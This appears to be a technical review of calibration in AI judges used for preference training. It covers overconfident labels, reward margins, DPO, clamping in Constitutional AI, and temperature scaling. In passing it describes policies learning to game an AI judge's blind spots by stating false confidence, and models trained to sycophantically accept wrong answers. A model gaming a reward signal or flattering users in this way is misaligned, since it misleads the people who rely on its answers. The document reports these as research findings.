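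Accuracy below 50 percent inflates the ECE. If Mistral-Nemo had stated 50 percent confidence every time, its ECE would still have been 30 points, so only about 44 of its 74 points come from confidence above 50 percent. For GPT-4.1-nano, 23 points come from low accuracy and 34 from high confidence. If accuracy was low because a judge had to pick the right answer in both orders to be counted correct, these figures compare confidence in one verdict with how often two verdicts were both right, which makes the judges look more overconfident than they were.

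Accuracy also accounts for most of the differences in calibration between judges. When a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, 13 of the 14 judges had an average confidence between 82 and 95 percent, though their accuracy ranged from 20 to 77 percent. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an average confidence of about 70 percent. The best-calibrated judges were right more often than the others but hardly less confident.

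Still, stated confidence was somewhat informative. GPT-4.1's confidence was within ten points of either end of the scale on 38 percent of pairs, and it was right on 83 percent of those and about half of the rest. Llama-3.3-70B was right on 54 percent of the pairs where it was that confident and on 33 percent of the rest.

Stated confidence was high but seldom extreme. GPT-4.1's was within five points of either end of the scale on only 1 percent of pairs. By the same arithmetic as before, about 98 percent of its ten votes went to the winner on average, and its token probabilities averaged about the same. A confidence of 0.90 converts to a reward margin of 2.2, and 0.98 converts to 3.9, so using votes or token probabilities instead of stated confidence nearly doubles the margin that a reward model would learn from the same judge.

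Counting votes raised the ECE of nine judges and lowered that of five. Three of those five were DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained on its outputs, whose ECE fell from 31 to 15 and from 27 to 18 points. These models write long reasoning before giving a verdict, and the reasoning can differ from run to run. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had to give the verdict before the explanation, which left little room for variation. However, o3-mini also reasons first, and its ECE rose slightly.

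### What written reasoning does to a probability

When a judge writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning usually determines the verdict. If the reasoning concludes that answer A is more accurate, the next token is almost certain to be "A". The token probability measures how clearly the verdict follows from that particular piece of reasoning. It doesn't account for the chance that the judge's reasoning would lead to B on another run.

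Write $r$ for the reasoning. The judge's overall probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(A\mid r).$$

Suppose the judge argues for A in seven runs out of ten and for B in three, and that each time the verdict follows the argument with probability 0.99. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696. But a developer who reads the token probabilities from a single run will see 0.99 or 0.01 and never anything close to 0.7. One can also divide up the variance of the verdict, counting A as 1 and B as 0:

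$$\underbrace{P(A)\,[1-P(A)]}_{0.212} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\big[P(A\mid r)\,(1-P(A\mid r))\big]}_{0.010} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_r\big[P(A\mid r)\big]}_{0.202}.$$

About 95 percent of the judge's uncertainty comes from the last term, the variation between lines of reasoning, which a single run doesn't show.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the effect. They ran GPT-4o and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of human-labelled answer pairs, RewardBench and MT-Bench. Each judge worked once with a brief written explanation before its judgement and once without. For GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers report the average standard deviation of the probabilities over the possible judgements, with the judgement scale squeezed to run from 0 to 1. On RewardBench the results were:

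| Judge and task | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rating one answer | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o, rating both answers together | 0.042 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4o, choosing the better answer | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating one answer | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating both answers together | 0.054 | 0.106 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the better answer | 0.215 | 0.318 |

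Reasoning narrowed the spread in every case, including on MT-Bench. The change is most striking when GPT-4o chooses between two answers, where the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002. The standard deviation of a two-way choice is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so if all pairs were alike, these values would correspond to probabilities of about 0.996 and above 0.99999, and to reward margins of roughly 5.5 and 12.4.

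GPT-4o was close to certain even without written reasoning, so reasoning added to its certainty but something else must have caused most of it. GPT-4.1's near-unanimous votes on JudgeBench suggest the same, because there it gave its verdict before its explanation. One possible cause is that training for the best answer rewards near-certainty, as Wagner and Abend point out, whether or not the model writes anything first.

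### The mean against the most likely score

Many developers keep only the most likely rating from the judge's distribution. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60 percent chance of a 7 and a 40 percent chance of an 8, and gives answer B a 60 percent chance of a 7 and a 40 percent chance of a 6. The most likely rating is 7 for both, so they tie, but the mean ratings are 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, which favour A.

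Wang and colleagues found that in 92 of 120 comparisons, the mean of a judge's score distribution picked the answer people preferred more often than the most likely score did. Ties explain much of the difference. When GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 9 without reasoning, its most likely scores tied on 17 percent of RewardBench pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B's tied on 35 percent. On those tied pairs, the mean favoured the right answer 72 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 69 percent for Llama. The less likely scores, which a developer discards by keeping only the most likely one, therefore contain information about which answer is better.

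They also turned the two distributions into a strength of preference. Writing $X_A$ and $X_B$ for ratings drawn from the judge's distributions, they computed

$$m = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X_A - X_B]}{\mathbb{E}\,|X_A - X_B| + \mathrm{sd}(X_A - X_B)},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. In the example above, $m$ comes to about 0.54, a moderate preference for A. The most likely score allows only −1, 0 and 1. MT-Bench has several human votes for many pairs, so the researchers could compare these numbers with the average vote. Using the mean in place of the most likely score cut the mean squared error from 0.145 to 0.097 for GPT-4o and from 0.142 to 0.104 for Llama-3.1-8B. That brings the labels closer to the human share.

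The mean score is useful only if the judge's score distribution has some width, and writing an explanation removes much of that width. Dropping the written explanation raised accuracy at rating single answers on RewardBench by 6.5 points on average with the mean, and by 1.4 points with the most likely score.

Small judges do worse when they choose directly between two answers without first explaining their reasoning. Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, agreed with people on 75 percent of MT-Bench pairs with reasoning and 33 percent without. Wang and colleagues think direct comparison is harder, so a weak judge needs the intermediate steps. GPT-4o hardly needed them. Without reasoning, it gained about two points on RewardBench and lost a little over one on MT-Bench.

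### Reasoning models and likelihoods in the middle

The judges in that study were 2024 models that wrote a short explanation. Many newer models reason at length before they reply. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on estimating likelihoods, which is related to judging answers but not the same. Each item pairs a premise, such as a drought in the region, with a possible result, such as the crops dying or the water becoming contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each of 210 results from 0 to 100, and each model rated each result 30 times.

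People's ratings clustered at the bottom, middle and top of the scale, with many in between. The models rarely gave middling ratings, although GPT-5 did so more than the others. The models' typical ratings matched people's when people found a result very likely or very unlikely, but not on the items in between. A fresh group of participants reproduced the average human ratings of 30 items almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.98, so the middling ratings weren't noise.

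The models also varied far less from run to run than people varied from one another. When Kamath and colleagues turned up the randomness, the output often turned into random tokens before it varied as much as the human ratings. Asking the models to adopt different personas didn't help much either.

AI judges seem to give extreme scores even when they have considered alternatives. The researchers read 100 samples of the models' reasoning, and 90 of them discussed other ways things could have turned out. One model, asked whether someone with a flat bicycle tyre had pumped it up, noted that they might have replaced the tube or gone to a shop. Gemini 3 also wrote longer reasoning for items that people disagreed about more, with a correlation of 0.50. So the reasoning text reflects some of the uncertainty, but much of it is missing from the final score.

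Kamath and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort on a sample of 30 items and found no significant change in any model's median rating. They note that Mei and colleagues reported in 2025 that deeper reasoning increased overconfidence. The new result is evidence against a simple rule that longer reasoning makes judgements more extreme. It doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who compared some reasoning with none and read token probabilities, whereas Kamath and colleagues used stated numbers. Perhaps the early reasoning mostly settles the rating and further reasoning changes it little. However, in a follow-up test, Claude Opus 4.6 gave nearly the same rating every time without writing any reasoning.

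### Ratings on a scale

When rating quality, an AI judge can give fewer top scores than people do. In an early comparison, *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo rate about 4,000 answers from 1 to 7. People often gave a 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo did so less than 5 percent of the time and mostly gave a 5 or a 6.

An AI judge can favour different answers depending on whether it rates them separately or compares them. Bansal and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare answers directly, and in 59 percent of 42,000 pairs its choice didn't match the ranking implied by its own ratings, counting ties as a possible outcome. People were about as inconsistent, at 58 percent of 500 pairs. How a judge compares pairs is therefore poor evidence of how it will use a rating scale, and vice versa.

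*MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly narrow range of model scores in essay marking. Gemma 3 12B scored 48 practice essays for the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate school, on five traits from 0 to 6. Its scores bunched near the middle, while the human scores covered the whole range. The sample is small, and the choice of essays may exaggerate the contrast. There are six essays per question on average, and test publishers often print one example of each score level. If these essays were chosen that way, the human scores cover the range by design.

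The most detailed evidence comes from reviews of scientific papers. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) had five models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine learning conferences, and compared their ratings with those of the original reviewers. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the ratings, calculated from the share of reviews at each rating from 1 to 10. The last column gives the share of a model's ratings that would have to change to match the human distribution.

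| Reviewer | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratings to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.4 | 1.6 | – |
| OpenReviewer | 5.5 | 1.6 | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.5 | 1.1 | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.8 | 1.5 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3, shorter prompt | 8.0 | 0.3 | 83% |

Only DeepSeek-V3 spread its ratings more widely than people did. An 8 made up 59 percent of its ratings and a 2 made up 15 percent, while people most often gave a 5 or a 6. But the two peaks depended on the prompt. With a shorter prompt, the peak at 2 vanished and 93 percent of the ratings were an 8, so the model barely distinguished between papers.

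Gemma, the model that marked the essays, again gave higher scores than people did, and in a narrower range. Qwen also scored high, giving 88 percent of papers an 8 or a 9 under the shorter prompt. High scores alone do little harm in training, where only the differences between scores matter. Giving almost everything the same score is worse, because the training signal then barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

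GPT-5's scores came close to the human distribution, and it agreed with individual reviewers about as well as they agreed with one another. Its ratings under the two prompts were fairly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 for ICLR papers and 0.47 for NeurIPS. For every other model, Żurawicki and colleagues report agreement between prompts near or below zero, so the wording of the prompt affected the score more than the paper did. OpenReviewer, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on real reviews, matched the human distribution most closely, which suggests that the distribution of a judge's scores depends more on its training data than on its size.

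These reviews also included the reviewer's confidence in the rating, from 1 to 5, and the familiar pattern returned. People chose 1 or 2 in about 9 percent of reviews, while no model did so in more than 0.2 percent. DeepSeek-V3 gave a 4 in 99 percent of its reviews, and Qwen gave a 5 in 77 percent under the shorter prompt. GPT-5, whose ratings of papers looked much like human ones, still gave a 4 in 97 percent of reviews under the longer prompt and 73 percent under the shorter one. Developers can't use a confidence score that hardly ever changes to decide which ratings to trust.

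Small judges also give extreme scores to single answers when asked for a probability. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked eight open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters for the probability that an answer was correct, on tasks from arithmetic to summarisation. The average Brier score was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. Brier scores on individual test sets ran from 0.125 to 0.875. Each test set had 24 items, so a judge that answered only 0 or 1 would get exactly those two scores by being wrong 3 times (3/24) or 21 times (21/24). The match may be a coincidence, but an average of 0.414 is hard to reach unless the judges are often confident and wrong.

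### A reward model trained on human labels

Models can produce well-calibrated preference probabilities when their training encourages it. In 2022 Anthropic trained reward models on crowdworkers' choices between two chatbot replies, then tested how well the models' scores predicted crowdworkers' choices on held-out pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the rewards of two replies differ by 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring reply 73 percent of the time. Such predictions matched people's choices very closely when the reward model was trained only on judgements of helpfulness. A reward model trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements was slightly underconfident.

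The labels were hard, meaning they recorded which reply a crowdworker preferred but not by how much. Crowdworkers could say how strongly they preferred a reply, but Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and counted all others equally. The intermediate probabilities therefore came from disagreement among the crowdworkers. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63 percent of the pairs they checked.

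The comparison with the judges on JudgeBench is imperfect, because the reward model had to predict the choices of the same pool of people whose labels it was trained on, while the judges had to find errors and had not been trained on labels from that benchmark. Still, the contrast suggests that the reward model was well calibrated because of its human labels, and that training it on an AI judge's near-unanimous verdicts would not have had the same effect.

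A reward model can also be well calibrated on average and still fail in the way Zhang and colleagues found, with reward margins that don't separate contested pairs from agreed ones. For example, everyone might prefer the higher-scoring reply in half of the pairs with a margin of 1, while only 46 percent of people prefer it in the other half. The average is still the 73 percent that a margin of 1 predicts, so the model counts as calibrated.

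Anthropic's result also held only for replies like those in the training data. On a separate set of comparisons written by people, the reward model was confidently wrong in a few similar cases. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the other, it gives a fluent explanation but gets the number of electors wrong. The reward model scored the second reply much higher. Anthropic also found that its reward models became unreliable as reinforcement learning pushed the policy to much higher scores.

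## What extreme labels do to the trained model

Suppose 70 percent of people prefer one answer to another, but an AI judge estimates 99 percent. Training converts the judge's probability into a reward and the reward into odds, and both conversions enlarge the initial error of 29 percentage points.

### From a label to the policy's odds

Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives the reward margin that a soft label $p$ asks for:

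$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The best policy under the drift penalty multiplies the starting model's odds between two answers by exp(margin/β). Substituting the margin removes the logarithm:

$$\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

So training raises the judge's odds to the power 1/β. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026. The last three columns show how many times the odds of A over B grow:

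| Label | Margin | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 4,800 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 4 | 16 | 1 million |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 99 | 9,801 | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |

If β is 1 and the starting model writes answers A and B equally often, a label of 0.7 in favor of A produces a policy that writes A 70 percent of the time. A smaller β exaggerates the preference. With β at 0.1, even an accurate label of 0.7 almost eliminates B, so between two ordinary answers it hardly matters whether the label is 0.7 or 0.99.

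How extreme the label is matters a great deal for odd answers, which the penalty is meant to prevent. Suppose the starting model writes an odd answer a million times less often than a normal one, and the judge prefers the odd answer. At β = 0.1, a label of 0.6 leaves the odd answer about 17,000 times rarer than the normal one, while a label of 0.99 makes it 9 × 10¹³ times more common.

Overconfidence has the same effect as a weaker penalty. A judge that gives 0.95 where people split 70–30 makes the margin 3.5 times too large, which is equivalent to dividing β by 3.5. The developer could compensate by raising β if the judge inflated every margin by the same factor, but judges are often nearly certain about contested and clear pairs alike, so no single β can correct both.

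The starting model can also make a policy one-sided. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse, where a starting model split 99 to 1 suppresses a minority opinion. It also finds that replacing the Kullback–Leibler penalty with one based on a related measure of drift doesn't help. Suppose people prefer B by 70 to 30, but the starting model writes A 99 times out of 100. With the penalty weight β at 1, the best policy still writes A 98 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it writes B 98 percent of the time. Neither policy is close to the 70–30 split, even though the label was accurate.

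### Labels of exactly 1

Fitting a hard label exactly requires an infinite margin between the two answers. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the drift penalty then stops working, and the best policy never writes the rejected answer, whatever the value of β. This can happen even when people disagree. If 80 percent of people prefer A and three people label the pair, all three choose A about half the time, and the data then show a preference of 1. With a single label per pair, every preference looks unanimous.

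"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that extreme labels do less harm in RLHF with a separate reward model, because in practice the reward model underfits hard labels and the reward differences between answers stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection. In a toy experiment, DPO was trained on one comparison of each pair among three answers, where A beat B and C, and B beat C. The probability of A went to 1 at every penalty weight tested. In these experiments, DPO also drove the probability of an answer that never won towards zero. This is worrying because a small dataset will contain many answers that appear only once and happen to lose.

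The toy policy had a separate adjustable number for each answer, whereas a language model can't change one answer's probability without affecting many others. So the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how far extreme labels would push a real model. IPO, an alternative loss from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, gives the margin a finite target.

Labels just below 1 cause a milder version of the problem. Moving a label from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the margin, as much as moving it from 0.50 to 0.67. Such margins would be meaningful only if the judge's token probabilities were accurate to the second or third decimal place.

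### What keeps margins finite in practice

With a hard label, each training update widens the margin in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives the preferred answer. This factor falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.01 when P reaches 0.99, so the margin's growth slows sharply and early stopping leaves it at a moderate value. With a soft label of 0.7, the update is proportional to 0.7 − P, so training narrows the margin once P passes 0.7.

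In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied continued training by running DPO on Mistral-7B for ten passes over the data and testing the model on 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

| Passes over the data | Accuracy | Confident errors | ECE | Confident errors with capped margin |
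|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.28 | 1,591 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 0.32 | 1,612 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.39 | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.41 | 1,480 |

The last column comes from a version of DPO in which the loss stops rewarding growth in a pair's margin once it reaches a ceiling. The ceiling cut confident errors by 35 percent after eight passes but only 2 percent after one, which supports the idea that margin growth causes the damage and that a single pass avoids most of it. Margin growth is only part of the explanation, because the capped model's ECE still rose from 0.28 to 0.36. Qwen3-8B, however, showed no runaway margin growth under ordinary DPO.

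Conflicting labels also reduce margins. One network scores every pair, so similar pairs with opposite labels pull the same parameters in opposite directions. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured this by training reward models on a human preference dataset with some labels swapped at random. Swapping about 16 percent of the labels halved one model's average margin, while halving a larger model's margin took about 33 percent. Accuracy fell much less, and the first model still ranked more than 61 percent of pairs correctly with 30 percent of the labels swapped.

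Disagreement among human annotators should hold margins down in the same way, while an AI judge's more uniform verdicts provide less of this restraint.

### Soft, hard and clamped labels in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which introduced RLAIF, reports this problem. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They generated 182,831 pairs of replies, mostly to prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. For each pair, the judge received one of 16 written principles, such as a request to choose the less harmful reply, and had to answer A or B. The researchers then trained one reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

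When the judge answered without reasoning, soft labels taken from its token probabilities gave much better results than hard labels. Bai and colleagues suspect this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, as they were on test questions with known answers.

The researchers asked the judge to reason before answering. Its verdicts improved, but its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, because the written reasoning usually settles the choice. A policy trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. To correct this, the researchers clamped the probabilities, replacing any outside a set range with the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80 percent helped slightly and clamping to 40–60 percent helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results.

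Clamping the judge's probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent limits the target margin to 0.41, and clamping them to between 20 and 80 percent limits it to 1.39. Clamping keeps the judge's choice and any probability already inside the range, but it discards differences in strength outside the range. With the 40 to 60 percent range, for example, 0.65 and 0.999 both become 0.6. This judge's probabilities were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so clamping to that range left little more than two labels, 0.4 and 0.6, which were in effect hard labels with a finite target margin.

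Margins add up across comparisons, so even small ones can matter. Suppose a judge sees four replies to a racist question, each a little more reproachful than the one before, and prefers each to the previous one with probability 0.99. The three margins between the mildest and the harshest reply add up to 13.8. With a probability of 0.6, they add up to only 1.2, equivalent to a 77 percent preference for the harshest. This is one plausible way for confident labels to produce extreme responses, though Bai and colleagues didn't test it.

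Clamping doesn't calibrate the judge. If the judge is right on 90 percent of pairs, a label of 0.6 is far too low. Wrong verdicts also still push the policy in the wrong direction, though less strongly.

There is also little evidence that clamping helps. Bai and colleagues list it among several changes that seemed "qualitatively" to improve the responses, but give no table comparing the three kinds of label. The other changes included averaging over the principles and rewriting them to discourage accusatory replies. Training for too long could also produce harsh replies, or boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The reward model also learned from human helpfulness labels, so clamping the harmlessness labels probably reduced the weight of harmlessness in the reward, which could explain some of the improvement.

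Still, the clamped labels contained enough information to train on. Crowdworkers rated the resulting policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on soft labels from a judge that didn't reason.

### Does a better-calibrated judge train a better policy?

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran a more controlled comparison on mathematics. They trained Qwen3-1.7B using a judge's probability that an answer was correct as the reward. In one run, this probability came from the next-token probabilities of a 27-billion-parameter model. In another, it came from a version of the same model with an output layer trained for making decisions. They calibrated both judges on the same labelled answers before training began. Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which built the second judge.

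| Reward | ECE on the policy's answers | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Judge, token probabilities | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Judge, decision layer | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

The decision layer had about half the calibration error, but the policy trained with it was only 1.3 points more accurate. That difference could be chance (p = 0.16), and there was only one training run for each reward, so this is weak evidence that calibration improves the policy.

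The experiment was also a mild test of overconfidence. It used the probability itself as the reward, so answers rated 0.99 and 0.01 differed by only 0.98, whereas their log-odds would have differed by 9.2. The token-probability judge also underestimated the policy's accuracy, with rewards averaging 9 to 13 points below the true figure.

The effect of extreme labels also depends on the training algorithm. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each problem, eight in this case, and compares each answer's reward with the group average. In 57 percent of the groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so the policy could learn little from either judge's rewards. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the answers get 0.9 and half get 0.1, they end up with the same scaled rewards as if they had received 0.6 and 0.4.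 This removes uniform exaggeration, but it also makes tiny differences on a contested prompt count as much as large differences on a clear one. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out the division so that the reward would keep its scale.

Overconfidence can also weaken a reward of this kind, because a judge that is too generous to wrong answers narrows the margin between their rewards and those of right answers. Overconfidence in pairwise choices widens the margin instead. In a run that used only problems the policy usually failed, the decision layer gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17 percent were. The reward in this run also included credit for partly correct reasoning. Right answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, where an answer key would have given 1 and 0. The policy scored 74.1 percent on MATH500, compared with 75.3 percent for one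 trained on the same problems with the answer key, though the gap could be due to chance.

### Policies that sound certain

Preference training can also make a policy sound more certain of its own answers, even when the judge isn't overconfident. If people tend to choose confident answers, a judge that predicts their choices accurately will favour those answers too.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found this preference in reward models. They added a confidence score to answers from RewardBench, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in that score, the reward models consistently favoured the more confident copy, even if the answer was the worse one of its original pair. The researchers also found that models gave themselves high confidence scores much more often after preference training than before it.

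They tested two corrections with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF. PPO-M retrains the reward model on copies of each answer, so that it prefers high confidence on the better answer of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the answer, and calculates

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5),$$

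where $\hat r$ is that score, Δ is a running average of past scores and $s$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Stating 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward of an answer that scores one point above average, and subtracts 0.8 from one that scores a point below.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama3-8B answering without reasoning had an ECE of 0.17 after ordinary PPO, 0.12 after PPO-M and 0.05 after PPO-C. Accuracy stayed between 76 and 77 percent. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, PPO-M lowered ECE by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

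But the policy's stated confidence was hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, its AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.58 with all three methods, where guessing gives 0.5. The corrections mostly lowered confidence on right and wrong answers alike. PPO-C also compares scores across prompts, although Bradley–Terry training only makes score differences meaningful between answers to the same prompt. A wrong answer to an easy prompt could therefore score above average.

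Huang and colleagues found a similar change in token probabilities when they compared five base models with their post-trained versions on factual questions. The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase within each pair. Post-training includes instruction tuning as well as preference training, so the increase can't all be attributed to preference labels. Some of the increase also came from the chat format, but when the researchers removed it from three post-trained models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models.

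Rewarding a model for agreeing with false claims has a much less certain effect on calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for accepting a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and up to 0.5 more for confident language. ECE on 1,000 multiple-choice questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Sahoo then used held-out questions to correct each model's probabilities, which cut ECE by 40 to 64 percent. After this correction, the sycophantic model had an ECE of 0.042, against 0.037 for a model fine-tuned on correct answers. Sahoo reads this difference as lasting damage, but the base model, without any fine-tuning, did worse than both at 0.060. The training was short, and the model had resisted the planted answers in two of three sampled prompts beforehand, so more training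 might have had a larger effect.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A developer can also make calibration part of the policy's reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence $q$, then rewarded it with

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. A wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence earns −0.81, and one given with 0.1 earns −0.01.

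If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence $q$ equals $p$, where the reward is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability, rather than by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. This is no longer always true if a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being correct would then earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

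Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and also tested it on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

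In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports this for the unfamiliar tasks. On HotpotQA itself, ordinary training improved ECE, because accuracy rose enough to close part of the gap with the model's stated confidence. The Brier term improved calibration in both settings, though accuracy on HotpotQA was about one point lower. In a separate run on mathematics, it gave an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the correctness reward alone.

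These experiments took $c$ from an answer key. If an AI judge supplied it instead, the same formula would teach the policy to predict the judge's approval. If the judge missed a certain kind of error 95 percent of the time, the policy would do best by stating 95 percent confidence in answers with that error.

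## Calibrating the judge

Developers can correct an overconfident judge before anyone trains on its labels. Methods range from adjusting one number after the judge has answered, which takes the least compute, to retraining the judge, which takes the most.

### Temperature scaling and its relatives

Temperature scaling divides the judge's log-odds by a constant $T$, called the temperature:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

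With $T$ at 3.5, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.70 and 0.99 becomes 0.79. Probabilities above 0.5 stay above 0.5, so no verdict changes, and the verdicts keep the same order of confidence. The developer runs the judge on some labelled pairs and chooses the $T$ that minimizes the cross-entropy loss. A value above 1 means the judge was overconfident.

In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, the best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Using one temperature per model cut ECE to between a third and a sixth of its former value but did not change the rates of false alarms and misses. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which used questions about whether one thing directly causes another, a higher temperature likewise improved Gemma-31B's ECE and Brier score without correcting any of its wrong answers.

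In RLAIF, temperature scaling with a single temperature $T$ adds little to what the drift penalty can already do, because it has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the penalty's coefficient β by $T$. If the developer rounds the labels to 0 or 1, as standard DPO requires, temperature scaling has no effect. It is more useful when each type of prompt gets its own temperature, or when the developer mixes AI labels with human ones and needs both on the same scale.

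The labels used to fit the temperature also matter. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, fitted temperatures to small image and text classifiers, once on single-answer labels and once on the split of human votes. On sentence pairs with 100 votes each, the temperature fitted to the vote split was 2.2 to 3.5 times as high as the one fitted to single-answer labels. On photographs, where people rarely disagree, it was about 1.3 times as high. These models are far smaller than any AI judge, but the cause is general, since a majority label leaves out the minority's votes. A developer who wants a judge's confidence to match the share of people who would choose an answer should fit the temperature to individual votes.

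Fitting one or two numbers takes few labels, but more than a handful. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) rescaled judges' scores with a slope and a constant for each scoring criterion. With fewer than about 40 human-rated examples, the researchers couldn't tell whether this helped. Putting the same examples into the judge's prompt worked better.

Platt scaling also uses a slope and a constant, applied to the log-odds:

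$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right).$$

The constant $b$ moves every probability in the same direction, which helps when a judge is too generous to every answer. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared corrections for the pooled verdicts of many judges. Pooling had produced lopsided errors that temperature scaling couldn't fix, and Platt scaling was the most reliable correction. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising step function, overfitted because the pooled scores took only a few distinct values.

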